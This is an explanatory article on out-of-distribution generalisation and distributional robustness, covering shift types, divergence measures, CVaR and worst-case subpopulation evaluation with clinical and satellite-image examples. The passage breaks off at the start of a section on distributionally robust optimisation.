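# Distributional robustness, stability, invariance and flatness as properties behind out-of-distribution generalisation

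## Distribution shift, and judging a model before test data exist

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation means that a machine-learning model performs well on data from a different distribution than its training data. Standard machine-learning theory assumes that the two distributions are the same. In practice they often differ because populations, instruments and record-keeping change, so a model that did well in testing can do badly in use. Researchers have proposed several quantities as signs of how well a model will handle such changes, including distributional robustness, stability, invariance and flatness. Developers can compute these before deployment from only the model and its training data.

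Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and must decide in December whether to use it on next year's patients. It has years of records on past patients but none on those who will arrive from January. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, simulated a similar decision with records from a Boston hospital. They trained neural networks on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 to predict, four hours after admission, who would develop sepsis within a week, then tested them on patients from 2017–2019. The networks' AUROC was 0.090 lower on the later patients. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who does not (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect).

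To put that in clinical terms, they imagined 100 consecutive patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, and doctors who act on any predicted risk above 10%. Based on the 2008–2010 results, the doctors would expect 25 false alarms and 4 missed cases, but on the later patients they would get 32 false alarms and 5 missed cases.

Seven years is a long time to leave a model alone, but the decline can come sooner. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical AI systems for 18 to 24 months after one healthcare organisation had put them into use, with no change to the models. The sepsis system had an AUROC of 0.80 at validation, 0.79 in its first six months of use and 0.75 after that. Its calibration slope fell faster, from 0.99 to 0.86 to 0.69. (The ideal slope is 1; below that, the high predicted risks are too high and the low ones too low.)

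### Risk, and what a hold-out set measures

Write $x$ for the inputs (vital signs, laboratory values), $y$ for the label (sepsis or no sepsis) and $f_\theta$ for a model with parameters $\theta$. The training distribution $P$ is the probability distribution over pairs $(x, y)$ that produced the training data. The test distribution is the one that produces the cases on which people will judge or use the model, and $Q$ stands for any test distribution that differs from $P$. A loss function $\ell$ gives each prediction a penalty. The risk of a model under a distribution $D$ is its expected loss there:

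$$R_D(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big].$$

Nobody knows $P$ exactly, so ordinary training uses the data as a stand-in and picks the parameters that minimise the average loss on the $n$ training examples, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$. This is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). If test cases also come from $P$, a low average loss on enough training data is a good sign that the risk is low. The survey *Towards Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) defines the OOD problem as the case where the test distribution differs from $P$ and is unknown during training, for instance because the test data lie in the future, as they do for the hospital in December.

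Training data often come from several labelled sources or conditions, called environments or domains, each with its own distribution $P_e$. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, includes a tumour-detection dataset whose environments are five hospitals and a wildlife dataset whose environments are 323 cameras. Guo and colleagues used spans of years as environments. Environments also allow a stricter standard of success. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) defines OOD risk as the worst loss across all possible environments, whereas Liu and colleagues require only low risk under the one test distribution encountered.

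The usual check on a model is its average loss on a random hold-out set. The hospital sets aside, say, 15% of its records at random and trains on the rest. Because the split is random, the held-out cases also come from $P$, so their average loss estimates $R_P$ and doesn't depend on $Q$. If two hospitals have identical records up to December, and one opens a trauma centre in January while the other carries on as before, their hold-out scores are the same but their risks next year may be far apart. A larger hold-out set doesn't help, because it only narrows the margin of error around $R_P$.

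Testing on data from a later period or another hospital is more informative, and both are common in medicine. But each test measures the risk under only one other distribution, and next year's data may follow yet another.

### Kinds of shift

Probability theory allows two ways of splitting a joint distribution,

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y),$$

and the standard names for shifts follow from which factor moves and which stays put.

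In a covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes and $P(y \mid x)$ does not. The example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) is a vision model that learned from daytime images and has to work at night. Contrast and brightness change, but the correct label for a pedestrian stays the same. Such a model can still fail, because ERM fits the parameters to inputs that were common in training and does little to constrain the model's behaviour on other inputs.

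In a label shift, $P(y)$ changes and $P(x \mid y)$ does not. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) uses influenza as an example. During an outbreak more people have the disease, but it produces the same symptoms. If 5% of a clinic's patients have flu, and 80% of patients with flu cough compared with 10% of the others, then by Bayes' rule the probability of flu given a cough is $0.04/(0.04+0.095)$, about 30%. If an outbreak raises the share of patients with flu to 20%, this probability rises to $0.16/(0.16+0.08)$, about 67%. A model trained before the outbreak would still predict about 30%. Label shift is a natural assumption where the label causes the inputs, as diseases cause symptoms.

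Conditional shift, often called "concept shift", is a change in $P(y \mid x)$, or how the label depends on the inputs. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the pure form, in which $P(x)$ stays fixed. If a hospital adopts new diagnostic criteria for sepsis, a chart labelled "no sepsis" last year may be labelled "sepsis" this year, even though every reading on it is the same. The label shift in the flu example also changed $P(y \mid x)$, so the two categories overlap. Under label shift, however, the whole change follows from the new prevalence, so anyone who can estimate the prevalence can correct the predictions, whereas pure conditional shift provides no such rule. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift* gives a method for making the label shift correction from a classifier's outputs on unlabelled cases.

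The likely kind of shift depends on the type of data. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, report from earlier benchmark work that covariate shifts dominate in images and text, while conditional shifts are common in tables of data. They explain that tables often lack variables that matter, so the relationship between the recorded inputs and the outcome differs from place to place. Conditional shifts are therefore likely to be common in hospital records, most of which are tables.

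In subpopulation shift, the test data contain the same kinds of case as the training data, but in different proportions. If $P_g$ is the distribution of cases in group $g$, the training distribution is $P = \sum_g \alpha_g P_g$ and the test distribution is $Q = \sum_g \beta_g P_g$, where $\alpha_g$ and $\beta_g$ are the proportions of each group. Koh and colleagues report that a model that classifies land use from satellite images was 55.3% accurate on images from the Americas and 32.8% accurate on images from Africa. With nine American images for every African one, its overall accuracy would be about 53%. With equal numbers it would be about 44%, even though its accuracy on each continent would be unchanged.

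Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, break subpopulation shift down further:

- A spurious correlation is an attribute that goes with the label in training but not in deployment.
- Attribute imbalance means that some attribute is rare in training and no longer rare in deployment.
- Class imbalance is the same thing for a label, and so amounts to a label shift if the cases within each class stay alike.
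- Attribute generalisation means that deployment brings an attribute with no training examples at all.

The last of these fits the definition poorly, since a group with $\alpha_g = 0$ was not present in training. The smallest groups in real datasets often have $\alpha_g$ close to zero. In Waterbirds, a common benchmark for this problem made up of bird pictures on land and water backgrounds, the smallest group has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

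Real shifts usually combine several kinds of change. In the data Guo and colleagues used for sepsis prediction, the share of patients who developed sepsis fell from 12.7% in 2008–2010 to 10.6% in 2017–2019, and the share who were white fell from 75% to 62%. So both $P(y)$ and $P(x)$ changed. These percentages don't show whether the relation between inputs and label changed too.

### The size of a shift

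The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of cases to which it gives positive probability. A patient on a drug that came to market this year is outside the support of any training distribution from earlier years. Conditional shift, as defined above, compares $P(y \mid x)$ with $Q(y \mid x)$ at the same $x$, so the comparison is impossible where $P$ has no cases at that $x$. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) avoids this problem by pairing inputs from the two distributions at the lowest total cost and comparing the label distributions within each pair.

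For the size of a shift as a whole, a common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions over a finite set of outcomes $z$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_z Q(z)\,\ln\frac{Q(z)}{P(z)}.$$

For each outcome one takes the logarithm of how many times more probable it is under $Q$ than under $P$, and then averages these logarithms with $Q$'s probabilities as weights. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Let $P$ be a fair coin and $Q$ a coin that lands heads 80% of the time:

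$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P) = 0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.376 - 0.183 = 0.193.$$

Swapping the coins changes the answer to 0.223, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Suppose $P$ is a coin with two heads. Tails has probability zero under $P$, so the ratio for tails is infinite, and so is the divergence from $P$ of any $Q$ that can land tails. In general, the divergence is infinite whenever $Q$ puts any weight outside the support of $P$, even one patient in a million.

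### Three situations for evaluation

How a hospital can judge its model depends on what data it has from the distribution the model will be applied to. Yu and colleagues use this criterion to sort methods for evaluating OOD generalisation into three groups.

When labelled test data exist, performance testing means running the model and counting its errors. The difficulty is in deciding which shifts to test and how to divide the data into environments, and in keeping the test data out of the choice of training settings, since tuning on them inflates the score. The hospital can run such a test once next year's patients have come and their outcomes are known.

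When the test data are unlabelled, the task is performance prediction. In the survey's example, hospitals in Guangzhou may want to use a diagnostic imaging model trained on patients from Beijing and Shanghai. They have images of their own patients but no diagnoses. The sepsis hospital would be in the same position in the first weeks of January, because labels arrive later than inputs. For the sepsis system that Kopanitsa followed, the lag was 3 to 14 days.

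Average thresholded confidence predicts a model's error rate on new, unlabelled data. It uses labelled data from $P$ to set a confidence threshold, chosen so that the share of cases below it equals the model's error rate on those data. The predicted error rate is then the share of new cases that fall below the same threshold. Other methods measure how far the new inputs lie from the training inputs, or how often separately trained models agree on the new inputs.

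*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods for predicting a model's performance on 29 shifted datasets. Most did well on synthetic image corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts. Part of the trouble for methods that rely on confidence is that a model that has learned a spurious correlation can stay just as confident when the correlation no longer holds.

In December the hospital has no test data, so it can only examine the model's intrinsic properties. An intrinsic property is a quantity computed from a model and its training data alone. Judging a model by any such quantity also requires an assumption about the coming shift, because the training data cannot determine which shift will occur.

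In their survey, Yu and colleagues group distributional robustness, stability, invariance and flatness as properties behind out-of-distribution generalisation. Distributional robustness means low worst-case risk over a stated set of distributions. Stability is the size of the smallest distribution shift that makes performance unacceptable or overturns a finding. Invariance means that a model's relation between inputs or features and the label stays the same across environments. Flatness means that the training loss rises slowly when one perturbs the model's parameters.

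The survey gives these four properties as examples of what researchers have studied and does not settle how they relate to one another. It links three of them to families of training algorithms. Distributional robustness is linked to distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model against the worst distribution in a set; invariance to invariant learning, which looks for relations that hold in every training environment; and flatness to optimisers that seek flat regions of the loss. For stability, the survey names no matching family and refers instead to sensitivity analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how far an estimate moves when the data change a little.

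## Distributional robustness: the worst case over a set of distributions

In December the hospital cannot compute its model's risk under next year's distribution. It can, however, write down a set of distributions that might include next year's and compute the highest risk the model would have under any of them. That number is the worst-case risk. Most often the set contains every distribution within some distance $\rho$ of the training distribution:

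$$R^{\mathrm{worst}}_{\rho}(\theta) = \sup_{Q:\; d(Q,P)\le\rho} R_Q(\theta) = \sup_{Q:\; d(Q,P)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big].$$

Here $d(Q,P)$ measures how far $Q$ is from $P$. The supremum (sup) is the highest risk over the distributions in the set, or the value the risk approaches if none of them reaches it. The set is called the uncertainty set (many papers say "ambiguity set"), and $\rho$ is its radius. A model is distributionally robust over that set if its worst-case risk is low. If next year's distribution lies inside the set, next year's risk can't exceed the worst-case risk, but there is no such guarantee if it lies outside.

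*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when he knows only the mean and variance of demand. Scarf's set contained every distribution with that mean and variance. Such sets are often too wide, because very different distributions can share a mean and a variance. A set defined by distance from $P$ has an adjustable radius $\rho$, and at $\rho = 0$ it contains only $P$.

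Some researchers use the radius only to cover sampling error and shrink it as the data grow. A radius that has to cover a real shift can't shrink this way, because more records from before January don't make January's patients more like the earlier ones.

### What different distances allow

*Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) names two families as the canonical choices, f-divergences (often written "φ-divergences") and the Wasserstein distance. An f-divergence has the form

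$$D_\phi(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\phi\!\left(\frac{dQ}{dP}\right)\right],$$

where $dQ/dP$ is how many times more common a case is under $Q$ than under $P$, and $\phi$ is a convex function with $\phi(1)=0$. Taking $\phi(t)=t\ln t$ gives the KL divergence and $\phi(t)=(t-1)^2$ gives the χ² divergence. The χ² divergence, like KL, is infinite outside the support of $P$, so a ball of finite radius around $P$ contains only reweightings of it.

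In practice the ball is usually centred on the empirical distribution, which puts weight $1/n$ on each of $n$ records, and every other distribution in the ball reweights the same records. Reweighting can make elderly patients with a fever twice as common, but it can't add a patient whose combination of readings no past patient had.

Total variation, with $\phi(t)=\tfrac12|t-1|$, is an exception among the f-divergences. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities $Q$ and $P$ give any event, so a ball of radius 0.05 can include distributions that move 5% of the probability onto unseen cases. Kuhn and colleagues note that most papers add a restriction that rules this out.

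The Wasserstein distance measures how far one has to move the data points of $P$ to turn it into $Q$:

$$W(Q,P) = \inf_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\big[c(z,z')\big].$$

Each $\pi$ pairs cases from $Q$ with cases from $P$, $c$ measures how far apart two paired cases are, and the infimum is the smallest average $c$ over all pairings. Suppose every patient has a temperature of 38.0°C under $P$ and 38.1°C under $Q$. The KL divergence is infinite, while the Wasserstein distance is 0.1. With $\rho=0.1$, the ball allows everyone's temperature to rise by 0.1 degrees, or a tenth of the patients' temperatures to rise by one degree.

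A Wasserstein ball around a finite dataset contains both continuous and discrete distributions, as *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) points out. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018), a radius of zero gives the average loss on the data, while a radius as large as the greatest distance between any two possible cases includes every distribution, even one that puts all its probability on the single worst case.

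*Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) compares the worst-case distributions from a Wasserstein ball and from a relative of the KL ball in a numerical test, and describes the Wasserstein ones as more realistic. That won't hold everywhere, because the result depends on the cost $c$. Temperatures and pixel values have a natural cost, but for a hospital table with columns for sex, ward and insurance type, someone has to decide how large a difference in body temperature should count the same as a change of ward.

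Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares averages. It starts from a kernel $k(z,z')$, a function that scores how similar two cases are, and builds test functions $g$ as weighted sums of kernel functions:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(Q,P) = \sup_{\|g\|_k\le 1}\big|\mathbb{E}_Q[g]-\mathbb{E}_P[g]\big|.$$

The condition $\|g\|_k\le1$ limits the size of the test functions. With the common Gaussian kernel, the similarity of two cases falls towards zero as they move apart, so beyond a certain point extra distance hardly matters. A small MMD ball can therefore contain a distribution in which 1% of the patients have moved arbitrarily far, whereas a Wasserstein ball limits the product of the share that moves and the distance it moves. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, observe that MMD and Wasserstein sets both allow for new cases but are hard to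 compute with and often require restrictions on the loss or the cost.

### Two duals

With 100,000 records, finding the worst distribution in a KL ball means choosing 100,000 weights. An equivalent problem, called the dual, has only one unknown.

Pick any number $\lambda>0$. Multiply the weight of each case under $P$ by $e^{\ell/\lambda}$, where $\ell$ is the model's loss on that case, and rescale so that the weights sum to one. Call the result $Q_\lambda$. It is a version of $P$ tilted towards the cases with high losses. For any $Q$ in the ball, writing out the definition of the KL divergence gives

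$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,Q_\lambda) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P) - \frac{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]}{\lambda} + \ln\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\big].$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so the right-hand side is at least zero. Rearranging, and using the fact that $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)\le\rho$ inside the ball,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;\le\; \lambda\rho + \lambda\ln\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\big].$$

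(The same inequality follows from a formula of Donsker and Varadhan that Kuhn and colleagues prove in their survey.) $Q$ has disappeared from the right-hand side, which means that the bound holds for every distribution in the ball at once. It also holds for every $\lambda$, so the smallest value over $\lambda$ is a bound too. And it is exact: if one chooses $\lambda$ so that $Q_\lambda$ lies on the edge of the ball, at divergence $\rho$, both inequalities become equalities. Hence

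$$\sup_{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\|P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;=\; \inf_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\lambda\rho+\lambda\ln\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\big]\Big\}.$$

If the radius is too large for any $Q_\lambda$ to reach the edge of the set, the worst case is the highest loss in the data. The review *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) gives a dual for general f-divergences.

A simpler set limits the ratio $dQ/dP$ directly. If no case may become more than $1/\alpha$ times as common as before, then $Q$ is the distribution of some subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of $P$. The worst such subpopulation consists of the cases with the highest losses, and its mean loss is the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure that comes from finance. Writing $(u)_+$ for $u$ when $u$ is positive and zero otherwise, its dual is

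$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\ell) = \inf_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+\big]\Big\}.$$

For any threshold $\eta$ and any allowed $Q$, the mean loss $\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]$ is at most $\eta+\mathbb{E}_Q[(\ell-\eta)_+]$. Since $Q$ gives no case more than $1/\alpha$ times its weight under $P$, this is at most $\eta+\frac1\alpha\mathbb{E}_P[(\ell-\eta)_+]$. Some allowed $Q$ attains this bound when $\eta$ is the loss that separates the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases from the rest.

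Suppose model A has a loss of 0.1 on 90% of people and 0.6 on the other 10%, while model B has a loss of 0.2 on everyone. A is better on average, with a loss of $0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.6=0.15$ against 0.20 for B. With $\alpha=0.2$, the worst fifth of people for A consists of the 10% with a loss of 0.6 and another 10% with a loss of 0.1. Their mean loss is 0.35, while B's worst case is still 0.20. At $\eta=0.1$, the dual gives the same value for A, $0.1+\frac{1}{0.2}\times0.1\times0.5=0.35$.

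For any $\alpha$ of at least 0.1, A's worst case is $0.1+0.05/\alpha$. So A is better if the hospital cares only about subpopulations larger than half of all people, and B is better if it also cares about smaller ones. A KL ball leads to a similar trade-off. The two models tie at a radius of about 0.044, which lets the badly served group grow from 10% to 20% of people. A radius of about 0.51 lets it grow to half, and A's worst case is again 0.35.

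It would be wrong to conclude that B is the robust model and A is not. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, compare CVaR with sets that let in new cases. CVaR amounts to deleting a fraction of the cases with the lowest losses. Huber contamination, a model from robust statistics, instead replaces a random fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data with anything at all, and its worst-case risk is $(1-\varepsilon)\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]+\varepsilon\sup\ell$. A total variation ball of radius $\varepsilon$ combines the two effects, deleting the easiest cases and putting the worst possible ones in their place:

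$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\varepsilon}(\ell)+\varepsilon\sup\ell.$$

Suppose both models could have a loss of 1 on some kind of case missing from the data, and let $\varepsilon=0.1$. A's worst case is then 0.24 and B's is 0.28. A is ahead again because the new cases add the same amount to both losses and A does better on the remaining 90%.

If the loss has no upper limit, as with squared error, the worst-case expected loss can be infinite for every model, which makes it useless for comparing them. Chen and colleagues avoid this by using the data to learn a region that contains most of the probability. They allow contamination only inside that region and separately bound the contribution from outside it.

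### The worst subpopulation for a fixed model

Developers can minimise worst-case risk during training, which is called distributionally robust optimisation, or use it to evaluate an existing model. For evaluation, the CVaR of individual losses is often too harsh because it does not distinguish random errors from systematically poor performance on some group. Suppose a classifier gets 10% of patients wrong, completely at random, with a loss of 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The worst fifth of patients contains all the errors and an equal number of correct predictions, so its mean loss is 0.5, even though no kind of patient has an error rate above 10%.

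Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, therefore let the evaluator choose attributes $Z$, such as age, sex and race, and consider only subpopulations that one can pick out by those attributes. The conditional risk $\mu(Z)=\mathbb{E}_P[\ell\mid Z]$ is the model's expected loss on people with a given $Z$. Their measure, worst-case subpopulation performance, is

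$$W_\alpha = \sup_{Q_Z}\;\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim Q_Z}\big[\mu(Z)\big] = \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(\mu(Z)\big),$$

where $Q_Z$ ranges over all subpopulations that make up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of $P$. In the example of random errors $\mu(Z)$ is 0.1 for everyone, and so is $W_\alpha$. Nobody has to list the groups in advance.

The difficulty is that $\mu(Z)$ does not appear in the data. Each record shows one loss for one person. If $Z$ includes exact age and a dozen other attributes, there may be only one person with each value of $Z$, and that person's loss is mostly noise. Feeding the raw losses into the CVaR formula would bring back the figure of 0.5. So the evaluator has to estimate the conditional risk first, and Li and colleagues do this in two stages, using records from $P$ that played no part in training the model:

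1. On one part of the records, fit a regression $\hat\mu(Z)$ that predicts the model's loss from the attributes. Any machine-learning method will do.
2. On the $m$ records in the other part, apply the CVaR dual to the predicted losses, then add a correction for the regression's errors:

$$\widehat W_\alpha = \inf_\eta\Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha m}\sum_{i=1}^m\big(\hat\mu(Z_i)-\eta\big)_+\Big\} + \frac{1}{\alpha m}\sum_{i:\;\hat\mu(Z_i)\ge\hat q}\big(\ell_i-\hat\mu(Z_i)\big).$$

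Here $\hat q$ is the predicted loss that separates the worst fraction $\alpha$ from the rest. The correction is the average gap between actual and predicted losses among the people whom the regression places in the worst group. If the regression predicts a mean loss of 0.30 for the worst fifth, but their actual losses average 0.36, the first term is 0.30, the correction adds 0.06, and the estimate is 0.36. Statisticians call this debiasing. To use all the records, Li and colleagues split them into several folds, use each fold in turn as the second sample, and average the results.

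They prove that, under certain conditions, the error of the final estimate shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ even when the regression itself learns more slowly, and this allows ordinary confidence intervals. The correction repairs wrong predictions about the chosen group, but it can't repair a wrong choice of group. If the regression overlooks the people whom the model serves worst, the estimate describes some milder subpopulation and tends to come out too low. Subbaswamy and colleagues, who developed a similar estimator at about the same time, warn of this for small subpopulations: a heavily smoothed regression can average away a rare pocket of high losses. (Li and colleagues also argue that Subbaswamy's estimator does not remove the bias as claimed, and that the proof contains an error.)

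Choosing $\alpha$ takes some judgement. One option is to start from a group that one wants to protect and use its share of the data. Another is to fix the highest acceptable loss $\bar\ell$ and report

$$\alpha^* = \inf\{\alpha : W_\alpha\le\bar\ell\},$$

the smallest subpopulation size at which the worst case is still acceptable. Li and colleagues call this a certificate of robustness, and smaller values are better. If the limit is 0.25 and $Z$ identifies the group that model A serves badly, $\alpha^*$ is one third for A, so any subpopulation of at least a third of all people has a mean loss within the limit. For B it is zero. Asking how much shift a model tolerates, instead of how much loss a given shift causes, is also the idea behind stability.

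#### Warfarin doses

Li and colleagues' medical example is warfarin, a blood thinner whose right dose can differ between patients by a factor of ten. They had records of 4,788 patients for whom doctors had found the dose by trial and error. Earlier work had found that a linear model predicts the dose at least as well on average as more complicated models. To see whether this also holds for the worst-served patients, they compared linear regression, ridge regression, random forests and boosted trees, with all patient features as $Z$.

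The linear model performed about as well as the others at every subpopulation size, down to $\alpha=5\%$. The 5% figure comes from the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 and over. At that size all four models did badly, with losses up to six times the average. The comparison supports keeping the simple model but also raises concerns about using any of the four. It involves no shifted data, so it doesn't test whether $W_\alpha$ predicts performance under shift.

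#### Choosing among satellite-image models

Their other experiment does include such a test. Models had to sort satellite images from the WILDS collection into 62 categories of building or land use. They were trained on images taken up to 2013, and the later test images date from 2016 to 2018. Li and colleagues compared four neural networks. Three had first been trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Two of these were DenseNets, one with ordinary training (ERM) and one with a penalty from invariant learning (IRM), and the third was a network called DPN-68. The fourth, CLIP WiSE-FT, started from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. WiSE-FT combines the parameters from before and after fine-tuning.

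On held-out images from the training years the four had nearly the same accuracy, and a developer who chose by average loss would have picked the DenseNet with IRM. Li and colleagues then estimated $W_\alpha$ on those same images, with $Z$ made up of location, region, cloud cover and other recorded details, and in a second version the true category as well. CLIP WiSE-FT had a much better worst case than the other three, and its lead grew as $\alpha$ became smaller. The later images bore this out:

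| Measure | CLIP WiSE-FT | DenseNet ERM | DenseNet IRM | DPN-68 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, images to 2013 | 61% | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| Accuracy, 2016–18 | 56% | 53% | 51% | 53% |
| Accuracy, Africa 2016–18 | 38% | 33% | 31% | 31% |
| Loss, images to 2013 | 2.78 | 2.78 | 2.44 | 2.75 |
| Loss, 2016–18 | 2.84 | 3.50 | 2.94 | 3.55 |
| Loss, Africa 2016–18 | 3.08 | 5.41 | 4.46 | 5.61 |

This is encouraging, since the measure identified the best model without any images from the later period. But it is one choice among four models, and earlier work had already shown that CLIP-based models do well on this dataset. The advantage is much larger in loss than in accuracy. CLIP WiSE-FT classified only 38% of the African images correctly, against 33% for the ordinary DenseNet, yet its loss was little more than half as high. Cross-entropy loss, used here, penalises confident mistakes heavily, so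 part of what $W_\alpha$ detected was probably overconfidence.

### Narrower sets

A ball around the whole joint distribution contains many shifts that will not occur in any hospital, and the worst case may well be one of them. Evaluators who know something about the coming shift can exclude such shifts from the set.

Subbaswamy and colleagues define the set of distributions by having the evaluator divide the variables into a fixed group $F$, a changeable group $M$ and the remainder $V$. The training distribution then factors as $P(V\mid M,F)\,P(M\mid F)\,P(F)$, and only $P(M\mid F)$ may change. In their main example, $M$ records whether doctors ordered a particular laboratory test, and $F$ contains the patients' demographics and disease status. Changing $P(M\mid F)$ therefore represents doctors ordering the test differently for the same population of patients.

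As before, the method looks for the worst subpopulation of share $\alpha$, but it must now take the same share $\alpha$ of patients at every value of $F$. A subpopulation with more old people or more sepsis is no longer allowed. In the dual, the single threshold $\eta$ becomes a function of the fixed variables, so that each kind of patient has its own cut-off:

$$\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\eta(F)+\frac1\alpha\big(\mu(M,F)-\eta(F)\big)_+\Big].$$

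Subbaswamy and colleagues tried this on a sepsis model trained on emergency patients at Hospital A, where doctors ordered the test for 11% of patients. At Hospital B, in the same health network and with a similar population, doctors ordered it for 23%. Using 10,000 held-out patients from Hospital A, the researchers estimated the model's accuracy on the worst-case subpopulation as they made that subpopulation smaller. When it made up 39% of the held-out patients, its ordering rate had risen to 23%, and the model's estimated accuracy on it was roughly equal to the model's actual accuracy at Hospital B.

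That is a surprisingly close match for a worst-case estimate. But they had to know Hospital B's ordering rate to find the right point on the curve, and in December nobody knows next year's rate. High accuracy is also easy to achieve here. Only 2.1% of the patients at Hospital A had sepsis, and because the method holds disease status fixed, a model that always predicted "no sepsis" would be 97.9% accurate in every subpopulation.

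They also compared the model with one designed to withstand changes in test ordering. The second model did increasingly better than the first as the subpopulations shrank, but the difference was significant only at shares of 10% or less. The method only reweights existing records, so, as they point out, it can't use records from an emergency department to evaluate how a model would do in intensive care, where events occur that never occur in the emergency department.

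Holding variables fixed doesn't always make the worst case plausible. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, show this with a simulated disease that half of the patients have. Doctors order a test for 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy, and a model that uses the test order and the result is 75% accurate. With $\alpha=0.27$ or less, the method of Subbaswamy and colleagues can select healthy patients who were all tested and sick patients who were all untested, so the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones.

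Thams and colleagues instead describe the shift with a few parameters. They start from a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and choose which variables may come to depend differently on their direct causes. In the example only test ordering changes. The log-odds of a test (the logarithm of the probability of a test divided by the probability of no test) go up by $\delta_0$ for everyone and by a further $\delta_1$ for the sick. Limits on the two numbers define the uncertainty set, and an evaluator can tighten them after looking at the worst case:

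- With no limits, the worst case is the absurd hospital that tests only the healthy, and accuracy there is 16%.
- With $\delta_1$ between −1 and 1, so that the gap between sick and healthy can't change too much, the worst case is a hospital that tests nobody. Accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing.
- With $\delta_1=0$ and a fall in the overall testing rate of at most 20 percentage points, the worst-case accuracy is 69%.

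The model is the same in all three cases. It is safe to rule out a hospital that tests only the healthy, but a hospital might test nobody, for example if it loses its laboratory. An evaluator who excludes that possibility gets a worst case of 69% instead of 50%. Thams and colleagues warn that the result will be too optimistic if the set leaves out important real changes.

With many parameters, finding the worst shift becomes a computational problem. One can estimate the loss under any given shift by reweighting the data, but large weights make the estimate noisy, and a search for the maximum tends to land where the noise is greatest. Thams and colleagues approximate the loss near the training distribution with a quadratic function:

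$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell] \approx \mathbb{E}_P[\ell]+\delta^\top g+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta.$$

The slopes $g$ and curvatures $H$ are covariances that one can estimate from the training distribution. For instance, if the loss tends to be higher for tested patients than for otherwise similar untested patients, the slope for test ordering is positive and more testing will raise the loss. Fast algorithms can find the maximum of this quadratic approximation within a given distance of $\delta=0$. The approximation gets worse as the shift grows.

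They tested the method on a classifier that predicts gender from computer-generated faces, with 31 parameters for how attributes such as baldness and lipstick depend on age and gender. The classifier's accuracy was 91.2% on the training distribution. Under the worst small shift that the quadratic method found, its accuracy averaged 87.4% over 100 repetitions, compared with the method's estimate of 86.3%. A search by reweighting found milder shifts, with an average accuracy of 88.9%, and its estimate of 82.1% was further off.

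Because the faces were synthetic, Thams and colleagues could generate new ones under each shift and check the estimates. Using synthetic faces also made the causal graph correct by construction, which a hospital can't assume about a graph of its own records. The method covers changes in how often the recorded attributes occur together, but it doesn't directly cover changes in how faces with the same attributes look, such as those caused by a new camera.

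## Training for the worst case: distributionally robust optimisation

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) makes the worst-case risk the target of training by solving

$$\min_\theta\;\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\;\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big],$$

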